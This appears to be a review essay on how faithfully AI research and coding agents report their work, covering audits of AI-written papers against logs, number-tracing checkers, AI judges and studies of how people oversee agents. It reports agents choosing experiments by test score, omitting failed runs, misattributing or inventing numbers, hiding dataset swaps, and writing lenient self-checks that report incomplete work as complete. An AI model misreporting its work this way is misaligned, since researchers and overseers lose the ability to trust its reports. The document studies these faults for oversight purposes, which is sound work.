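Research summaries can also mislead when every statement about the work is true. The invented page would largely pass a check like Yang and colleagues', because its faults are missing results and a false reason. Questions like Xu and colleagues' would reveal the missing results if someone wrote them from the log rather than the page. Decisions, rejected options and assumptions were a small part of the gap in bug fixing, where hidden tests define success, but they would probably be a larger part in research, where the agent also chooses how to measure success.

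Research agents may also work in teams, which adds another layer of reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helpers it assigns parts of a task, without verifying them. The summary that reaches the researcher could then match the lead agent's log and still be wrong about the experiments.

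These rates may not apply to the newest agents. The SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026, and the later experiments also used agents that are behind the current best. The studies also overlap, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all used SWE-chat. A lab would do better to measure its own agents by comparing the closing summaries of twenty recent runs with the logs.

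For now, a researcher can reasonably believe an agent that reports a failure. If the summary names a specific file or command, she can look it up in the log. She should treat a claim of success as unconfirmed and look for the action that tested it. If the summary mentions no failed attempts, she still knows almost nothing about whether there were any.

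## Audits of AI-run research projects

A coding agent usually ends its work with a short message, but a research agent may produce a complete paper with methods, results and conclusions. Several groups of researchers have checked these papers against the code, logs and result files behind them. Like the studies of coding sessions, these audits test whether an account is accurate and complete. They also cover choices that matter more in research, such as which experiments to report and how to explain a result.

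### Why a paper can't reveal selective reporting

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They looked for four faults: picking easy benchmarks (datasets for comparing methods), letting test data leak into training, choosing metrics that flatter the method, and reporting only the experiments with the best test results.

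Researchers normally choose between versions of a method by their results on one part of the data and keep another part, the test set, for a single final measurement. If test scores influence the choice, the winning score will tend to be too high, because some of it is luck.

To test whether AI research systems use test scores to choose among experiments, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiment. The AI Scientist v2 chose the originally top-ranked experiment 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% of the time after it. It had never chosen the originally bottom-ranked experiment, but chose it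 49% of the time once it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but less.

Suppose a system runs five experiments and writes a paper about only the one with the highest test accuracy, 91%. Another system runs only that experiment and also gets 91%. The two papers could be identical, and every number in both could match a results file. But the first system's 91% was chosen because it was the highest of five scores, so unlike the second system's, it isn't a fair estimate of accuracy. Even a careful reader couldn't tell which paper to trust less, because the only evidence of the difference is the four experiments the first paper leaves out.

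Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 projects for each fault, half of which contained it. They planted by hand the faults that were rare or absent in the systems' own work, mainly data leakage and metric misuse.

| Fault | Auditor's accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
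| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless to the auditor. For data leakage, this was partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers planted leakage by editing the code and logs, which would leave little or no trace in the paper.

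The logs didn't make the auditor reliable either. It flagged 78% of the faulty projects but also 30% of the sound ones. If 10 of 100 projects were faulty, it would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the sound ones, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. A newer model would probably do better.

An AI-written paper can omit a reason that the system recorded in its log. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset instead of using the one supplied. It wrote in its log that this was to speed up training or prototyping, but its paper mentioned neither the switch nor the reason. The AI Scientist v2 also used invented or reduced datasets in five of 20 runs, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this. In three of those runs, it reported 100% accuracy, although random errors in the supplied labels should have limited a valid score to about 70% or 80%.

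Other choices had causes that a system would be unlikely to give as reasons. When Agent Laboratory had to pick benchmarks from a shuffled list of 20, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, so a faithful rationale for those picks would have been that they were listed first.

### Papers that failed an integrity check

Later agents have had harder research problems and clearer rules. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems covered fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each problem, with no time limit. The instructions stated every condition a paper had to meet, including that its numbers must be traceable to log entries.

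An AI judge based on GPT-6 Astra then compared each paper with its code and records. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check, and none met all the scientists' conditions. Of the 114 that failed, 90 did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them.

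Newer agents did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. The problem may be shrinking, although the most successful agent used the same model as the judge.

An agent's reports can also mislead readers because its own checks are faulty. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its program for launching the experiments included only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so it reported "41/41" runs complete even though four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on this result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

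GPT-5.6 Sol's project was more encouraging. Its method needed more data than the target allowed and did worse than the baseline on all three new materials. The agent recognized these failures and made them the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a weakness, because the agent stopped trying to improve the method. For a researcher who relies on the paper, though, an honest account of a failed project is much better than a project that only appears to have succeeded.

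### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity check could mean that an agent invented an experiment or that it miscounted its training runs. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the benchmark's published judgments to see which was more common. The judge applied an average of about 18 integrity criteria to each submission, and a submission failed if it missed any one of them. Submissions met about 80% of the criteria overall, so many of the failed papers were largely accurate.

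In most failures, the paper's description was close to what the agent had done but not exact. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeats where the agent had run nine. Errors like these might not change a reader's conclusion. More seriously, one paper described a term in a physical model, but the final simulation never used that term.

Human annotators labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 reported results to the right source and could not support the other 53. For 47 of those 53, the same value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. After adjusting for how they had sampled the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put this share at 81%. They conclude that the unsupported numbers are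 typically misattributed rather than invented.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that a wrong one will often match something by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by slightly altering reported values to make them wrong. About 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files, and 72% did even when bulk data was excluded. An invented number could therefore easily be counted as misattributed.

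Some of the examples look like real mix-ups. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that was the baseline's score. Another reported an overhead of 1.57, but the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, and that match could easily be a coincidence. Four in five is probably closer to an upper limit on the misattribution rate than to a good estimate of it.

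Misplaced and invented numbers are equally unsupported for a reader, but they need different remedies. If agents copy real results into the wrong sentences, developers could prevent many errors by having software insert each number from a labeled result file. This would do less to stop an agent from inventing a result and saving it to such a file.

### Tracing a number to its source

Because a matching value proves so little, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around it. The checker takes a number from the paper, finds the result files that contain it after rounding, and compares the surrounding text with each file entry's label and location. The score for a match is

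score = (words in both) / √(distinct words in either × words in the paper's context).

Suppose a number's context in the paper has nine relevant words and the file entry has four, three of which also appear in the paper's context. Together they have ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 9) ≈ 0.32. The checker requires at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 in place of 0.8749, and certifies the original only if none scores as high.

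One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found the value 0.87487 under a nearly identical label and certified the reported figure. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify the number, and the annotators agreed that it had the wrong source.

The checker certified 85 numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of them (92%) to the right source. Its main weakness is that it certifies only about 23% of reported results. The annotators had also traced 80 of the 126 numbers it left uncertified in the labeled sample, so a lab that treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong about most of them.

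An AI model given the same evidence recognized nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Among numbers not used to tune the methods, both methods accepted the same 52, of which 51 were traceable. A lab could automatically accept numbers that both methods accept and have people check the rest, starting with those that matter most to the conclusion.

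Such a check covers only the numbers in the paper, so it would not reveal results that an agent left out. The checker for coding agents' reports has the same limitation.

### Best runs and abandoned claims

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes InnovationEval, an evaluation in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by people. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

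Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed.

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset can make luck look like a consistent improvement. Suppose a new method has no effect, and its accuracy varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best of twelve runs will be about 0.8 points above the average. If the agent picks the best of twelve runs on each of five datasets, it will probably report a gain on every one. These gains are consistent because the agent repeated the same selection five times, but readers usually take such consistency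 as a sign that a method works.

As with coding agents' reports, a passing mention would help only if it included enough detail. A reader cannot tell from "We report the best run" whether there were two runs or fifty.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite behavior. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data reaching a model has changed since its training. The researchers reviewed the agents' code and model calls and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. The agents started with strong claims, withdrew them when experiments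 failed, and ended up writing papers about negative results.

The audit also found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The coordinating agent caught all five before the final draft. It had specific instructions to double-check its helpers' work, so this doesn't show that agents would check without being told.

How honestly an agent reports its results may depend as much on the task as on the model. Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve, which can encourage keeping only the best runs. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to satisfy reviewers, who could value a careful negative result. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that overstated their results for Epoch AI, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their projects with it, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. With so few projects, attributing the difference to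 the task is only a guess, but a lab shouldn't assume that an agent that reported one project honestly will do the same on another.

An agent that withdraws a claim may replace it with another unsound one. In the project on changing data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper and had worked on the original study, called this "a huge leap". The agent was honest about its failed experiments, but a reader could still think they proved more than they did.

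### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

An accurate result can also come with a wrong explanation, as Newton's answer about dice did. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested for this in a simulated physics experiment. A detector in ice records light from passing particles. The agent had to find out whether the light's arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. The share of light that arrives within about a nanosecond of the first flash can distinguish them. The overall spread of arrival times, a more obvious measure, works only at some distances from the detector.

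For five of the runs, Eulig wrote instructions that deliberately included the false claim that electrons should produce the larger share of early light. All five agents checked the data and rejected the claim. One agent then chose the overall spread as its main measure and argued that the geometry of a muon's path alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table showed a total spread of only 6.73 nanoseconds at the shortest distance. It also dismissed the better measure for a reason that another of its tables contradicted.

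This is the closest any of these audits comes to catching a false scientific rationale, since the agent was explaining why its chosen measure was the right one. The rationale may still have been faithful, because the agent could have believed the wrong physics and chosen the measure for that reason. Eulig did not test what caused the choice. By contrast, the sentence about clean labels in the invented run was true but unfaithful.

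The muon rationale gave readers a chance to catch the error because it included a number they could compare with the table. If the agent had reported only its choice, or had written that the spread was "physically well motivated", readers could not have checked it so easily.

In three other runs, the contradiction was harder to see. The agents claimed that electrons produce the sharper initial burst of light, but Eulig calculated from the same data that 37% of the muons' light arrived in the first nanosecond at the shortest distance, compared with 17% of the electrons'. None of the agents had done this calculation, so a reader would have had to think of it and run it. The agents acknowledged limits on where their measures worked, but these caveats did not correct their wrong explanation of why the measures worked.

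Eulig found results that looked right but had a wrong or overgeneralized explanation in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in three of eight runs with two other models. These rates are very rough, because all the runs used the same physics problem and Eulig classified them after the fact. The rate also depended on the instructions. Three of the four Claude cases came from the five runs in which the agent had no guidance about what to measure.

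Eulig proposes testing an explanation under conditions the agent did not use, such as a different distance. This exposes explanations that claim too much. The remaining cases required recalculating the result with the correct measure, which researchers may not know when working on a new question.

### How common the faults are

The largest audit in which people inspected every paper found that the agents differed greatly. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write 39 papers on topics across computer science. Two of the researchers jointly examined each paper alongside its code and results.

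| Fault | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper did not match the results or code | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Work departed from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Codex wrote the most accurate papers, but they did not have the strongest evidence. It often presented its work as a pilot study, which kept its claims close to its results but left many papers with too little evidence. A lab that checked only whether the numbers matched would miss this weakness. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, an average of 13 per project, but often could not complete them.

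These rates describe agents that newer ones have since surpassed, and they depend on how strict the audit is. Zhang and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues' judge, looked for mismatches across a whole paper, but the two audits used different rules and tasks. No single figure can measure how often AI-written papers are inaccurate.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a well-presented paper can hide problems in the underlying work. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above a typical human submission to a leading machine-learning conference, and Codex's 4.93. When AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results, Claude Code's average fell to about 4.6 and Codex's to about 4.5, which erased most of Claude Code's lead. The two reviews used different AI systems and instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

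Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied 800 records of agents attempting research tasks, 100 from each of eight combinations of model and software. Experts used the records to develop a list of 45 failure patterns, such as claiming a result that the agent's code does not produce. The patterns recurred in all eight combinations. Fei and colleagues think they all arise because agents rarely check what they wrote against what they found and revise it.

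The same study provides more evidence that auditors need the underlying files. Experts labeled the failures in 50 of the runs. An AI judge that read only the transcript found 64% of those failures, while one that could also open the code, data and logs found 81%. The second judge also worked through a detailed set of questions, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

### AI judges and human readers

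Most of these audits rely on AI judges, and the choice of judge can change the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions from *Into the Unknown* using the same questions and grading rules. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. Their verdicts differed on eight submissions, seven of which only Claude passed.

Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same paper again, so chance explains little of the disagreement. Favoritism might explain some of it, since Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward agents from Anthropic, its developer, but the difference between developers was not statistically significant. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents highest, Anthropic's next and the open models lowest. The ranking therefore seems more reliable than the pass rate of 21 in 135, although 30 papers are too few to be sure. No human reviewed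 the disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

A judge can also miss problems by checking only the most prominent numbers. The original judge, which applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the claim-to-evidence checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers and 63% of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Many uncertified numbers are correct, so Claude Opus 5.5 may simply write in a way that makes its results hard to trace.

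None of these audits asked people what they believed after reading a paper and compared their answers with the log, so even a perfect judge would not have shown how the errors affected readers. Misstating the number of training rounds and reporting only the best run without disclosing it can each count as one failure, although the second is far more likely to lead a researcher to adopt a useless method. It is also unclear how many of these errors an experienced reader would have suspected.

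Kirgis and colleagues come closest to studying readers, because researchers who had worked on the same questions for months reviewed the agents' papers. The reviewers recommended rejecting both papers. One reviewer, David Africa, found the writing so hedged that it often obscured "what was actually done and found", and Nguyen found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". The agents had already been asked to rewrite their first versions to make them easier to follow.

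The agents' response to criticism probably made their findings even harder to understand. When AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added qualifications instead of designing better experiments. This kept them from overstating their results, and each qualification may have made a sentence more accurate, but together the qualifications obscured the findings so much that two experts struggled to work out what they were.

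## Interviews on what researchers and developers read and want

Few researchers seem to give their own agents' output as much attention as the two experts gave the AI-written papers they struggled to review. *Atlas* (2026), which tests a tool for exploring long agent runs, reports what 14 researchers who use agents said about their habits. Thirteen said they skim and concentrate on whatever looks important, and 12 ask the agent follow-up questions. Only two read a run's outputs from beginning to end. Seven said there was too much to review completely.

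Skimming makes sense when there is too much to read, but what the reader learns then depends partly on the page's layout. A researcher might notice an untuned baseline in a heading and miss it in the ninth paragraph. People who skim also don't always feel informed afterwards. Five of the 14 people often or always felt unsure whether the outputs addressed their research goal.

People can misremember how they read, or describe how they think they should. Their accounts are therefore worth comparing with what observers saw.

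### Developers' rules of thumb

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers described a lot of work before a run, such as restricting what the agent could delete and drafting a plan with it, and more work reviewing the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent during the run, and most never looked for its reasoning.

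Reviewing everything took too long, so they relied on four assumptions. The last column of the table compares these with evidence from earlier sections.

| Assumption | How one developer used it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed its plan | Looked at the plan and the end result, and ignored the steps in between | In the SWE-chat sessions, agents often dropped planned steps |
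| Passing tests mean correct code | Had the agent run the tests, then reviewed the results instead of the code | In the experiment with planted defects, people failed to fix most of those that passed every check |
| A quick look will reveal problems | Checked that the agent's changes fitted the reasons it gave | The reasons can fit the changes without having caused them |
| It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | Shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier | In the same experiment, beginners in Python fixed far fewer of these defects than advanced programmers did |

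Of these, the quick look is most like reading a rationale. The developer who described it could see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". In the invented research run, the same check would confirm only that the product reviews have clean labels.

Reading everything doesn't solve the problem either. The developer who shipped the Go feature said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but someone who barely knows a language can mostly judge only whether code looks plausible.

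Some developers reviewed code much more strictly when other people depended on it. One approved every line of serious code, because colleagues in meetings make decisions that rely on the developer knowing exactly how it works. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Expecting a colleague's question may do more to make a researcher read closely than any feature of the summary.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers also split their work into small tasks, which left little to watch. A research agent that runs for days makes many more choices between its plan and its result, so the first assumption is probably riskier for that kind of agent.

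### Larger surveys of researchers

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports a larger survey of researchers who write code, most of them at US universities. The paper analyzes 527 written accounts, each about one recent task, in which respondents explained what they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether its output was acceptable.

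Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts. Other common checks were inspecting the output, reading the code and looking at plots. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. These figures may understate what people did, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only checks that respondents mentioned. Someone who described looking at a plot did not count as having run the code that produced it. The survey also had no question specifically about the AI's explanations or logs, so it doesn't measure how many people read them.

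Researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their ability to do the task alone, so a researcher who says she is sure the code is right may mostly be expressing trust in the AI or in herself. Less experienced programmers rated the tool above themselves and experienced programmers did the opposite, but both groups reported similar checks.

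Other surveys suggest that checking AI output takes up a lot of researchers' attention. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI but spending substantial time verifying its output. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of 16 spreadsheet users said they double-check AI calculations by hand, and 75% worried about missing errors they would have caught by working manually. Half would still follow an AI's statistical recommendation over their own hunch.

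Questions about general habits, like those asked of the spreadsheet users, can lead people to describe how they work at their best. O'Brien and colleagues asked about one particular task, which makes this less likely.

### What observers saw

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use Cline, a coding agent. All four asked it for a script that finds the spreadsheet file with a "dashboard" sheet and copies data from it. They had no time limit.

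Three of the four participants read the planning conversation closely, and the other skimmed it. Their attention fell once Cline started writing and running code. Two looked around the room until it produced a result or a question, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title. In a survey afterwards, without the code in front of them, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

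Expecting people to know the number of functions is a harsh test, since little depends on it. Not knowing what the first function did is more serious. But the task was someone else's and nothing was at stake, and four people are too few to show how common the pattern is.

The engineer who refused to "read all of that" still noticed that the output was wrong by comparing it with what he had expected. He kept giving Cline clearer instructions until it was right. He didn't need the agent's text because the error was visible in the spreadsheet. If Cline had mishandled a kind of file that was not in the folder, the spreadsheet would not have shown the error.

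Scientists working on their own data checked more actively. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who study the arrangement of cells in tissue. The biologists used Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, which returns code and explanations along with its results. All ten inspected images to judge its work, and four opened data or results in napari, a separate image viewer. Eight had trouble following what the tool was doing while it ran.

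One doctoral researcher asked the agent to remove background signal from an image. The agent returned the processed image but kept working, and the researcher wanted to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing". The researcher then asked about some code notation, looked through files and logs, and confirmed in napari that the background was gone.

These biologists could check the agent's work without relying on its written account. If it drew cell boundaries, they could lay them over the original image and see whether they fit. This took effort (one participant got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt), and it tested only the result they were looking at. It would not reveal that the agent had tried three other methods first.

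Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. Scientists therefore do seem to have a habit of asking follow-up questions, but the records can't show whether they checked the answers they didn't follow up on somewhere else.

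### What scientists ask for

Ai2, an AI research institute, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. They came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), all were US researchers, and they discussed both tools they already used and more autonomous ones they expected. Ai2 presents the study as exploratory, so it is better evidence of the range of concerns than of how common each one is.

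Several of the scientists said they check AI-generated answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle errors in confident answers and about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favored hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that checking the answer is not enough, and that researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and what information it accessed. EconoTimes reports that Ai2 also calls for records of agents' actions and detailed controls over data access.

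The request for omitted sources is a good one, because readers can't tell from the page what was left out. Ai2 proposes testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence, but has not yet developed such a test with scientists.

The scientists disagreed about what to delegate to AI. One biologist would not use it to generate research ideas. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later. Some scientists welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if AI reviewed other people's unpublished work.

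An anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. However, in an integrity check of research papers written by nine agents, the most common reported fault was a mismatch between paper and code. The person who approves an automated description of methods therefore needs to know what happened in the research.

In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), participants were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. They could check whether the cited sources supported a recommendation, and change a checklist of steps before the agent began. Their willingness to rely on the agent doesn't show that they used these features to judge it better. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw reasons for a verdict opened fewer of the documents behind it.

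### What agent products show

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) examine what users can learn from current agents. Products commonly show a preview of the plan, live updates to it, and the material the agent is working with, such as recent messages and retrieved documents. Passi and Singh argue that many designs start from what is easy to display, such as a scrolling list of tool calls. Users often still can't tell why the agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy.

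Showing people every message doesn't help much. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer was only two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

They did their own fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer passed.

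As a made-up example, suppose five flies have average speeds of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimeters per second. The group average is 10. An agent that measures only the third fly also gets 10, but it would have got 6 from the first. The team discovered the agent's shortcut only by reviewing how it had reached its result, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

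Passi and Singh don't think rationales can replace this kind of review. They call asking an agent to narrate its reasons "a poor, if not harmful, substitute for reliable auditability", because such accounts can be long, incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. But they recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. The steps could come from the log, but the reasoning would have to come from the agent, so it would have the weaknesses they describe.

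The interviews give stronger support for showing researchers a few signals chosen for the task. In another of the lab's tasks, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which move in opposite directions when a fly walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. The plot replaced a lot of reading, but it could not catch every error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame while the plot still looks normal.

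People may ask for complete records but be reluctant to read them because they want the records for when something looks wrong. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 analysts checked AI-generated analyses. The analysts first asked what the AI had done, then checked whether the data made sense once something seemed off. But nothing on the invented page seems off, so the researcher would have no reason to open the log. Someone still has to choose a few things to show her. In the fly lab, a scientist who knew how flies walk made that choice, but the agent makes it when it writes its own summary.

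The fly cases come from one lab whose job was to look for agents' mistakes, so they don't show how often ordinary users would find such mistakes. Because Passi also worked on the developer interviews, the two studies are not fully independent.

### Influences that people don't notice

One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent is wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and is very confident when it is wrong. The developer could only have counted errors that someone noticed, so the true rate could be much higher, and more interviews would not reveal it.

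People may also be unable to say what led them to accept an agent's work. In Anthropic's trial with the farming data, most analysts chose what the agent leaned toward, but few mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. In an interview, the same analysts might sincerely have said that they make the important decisions themselves. A developer's explanation of why a result seemed trustworthy can be as plausible and unfaithful as an agent's rationale.

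Records made at the time would depend less on memory than interviews do. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, wants researchers to keep a short record of the choices that AI shaped. A lab could also ask researchers which parts of a run they had read, then compare their answers with the software's record of the files they had opened. This would show whether they had opened the log, but not whether the agent's reasons had changed their minds. To learn that, the lab would have to vary the reasons and see whether the researchers' decisions changed.

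## Trials of formats that make reasons checkable

A lab that distrusts free-text rationales can change the point at which readers see an agent's reasons, or what the agent has to supply with them. Studies have tested some of these formats on people, mostly in quizzes and fact-checking tasks. They have tested others only on the records, by checking whether software can trace a claim to a file. Tests on records alone are weak evidence about whether researchers end up better informed, because a record can become much easier to check without anyone reading it.

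### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question before they can rely on an AI system's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One version made participants answer first and let them revise after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another made them wait for the suggestion, and the third showed it only on request.

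These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a lab that chose its format by satisfaction survey would probably reject the most useful one. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Researchers presumably do, though perhaps less so after reading several summaries in one morning.

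In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used the answer-first version in a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and short explanations, and then gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Teams kept a correct first answer 98% of the time.

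Committing to an answer first also had a drawback. When one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time. Every team answered first, so we can't tell from the tournament how they would have done without this step.

Answering first probably helps most when people have good reason to trust their own answer. The trivia players were experts who competed for points. In Anthropic's farming-data trial, analysts who started with their own preference still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

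Before opening the page, the researcher in the invented run could write down what a fair comparison needs, even though she couldn't have chosen between the two datasets before the agent found them. If her list includes tuning both classifiers, she will notice that tuning is missing from the page. Writing the list would take a minute or two per run and require no change to the agent. I am extrapolating from these experiments, and this idea wasn't tested in them, but it addresses the hardest problem with the page, that nothing on it points to what is missing.

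### Evidence in place of argument

An agent could also provide the material behind its claim, such as a results file or a passage from a source, instead of an argument. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that people will use such material if it is close at hand. In the first pilot sessions, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI system. The researchers had to add a five-minute limit and ask participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict instead. Even then, participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, compared with 51.8% for the explanation and 41.1% for the verdict.

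Everyone in the experiment could open the evidence, so the results can't show how many mistakes the evidence helped people catch, but they do suggest limits to how much it helps. Participants who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so evidence may be least helpful to the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict. Some participants also gave extra weight to documents containing statistics and talked about "respectable sources", although the researchers had removed all source names.

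The trivia tournament offers more direct evidence that the content of an explanation matters. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one AI system supported a team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other disagreed with 80% confidence but cited the text of the question. The team preferred the explanation with the citation, switched answers, and was right.

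Another question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, using the right reasoning but the wrong arithmetic. The confidence score didn't reveal the mistake, but anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can find it, because the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen.

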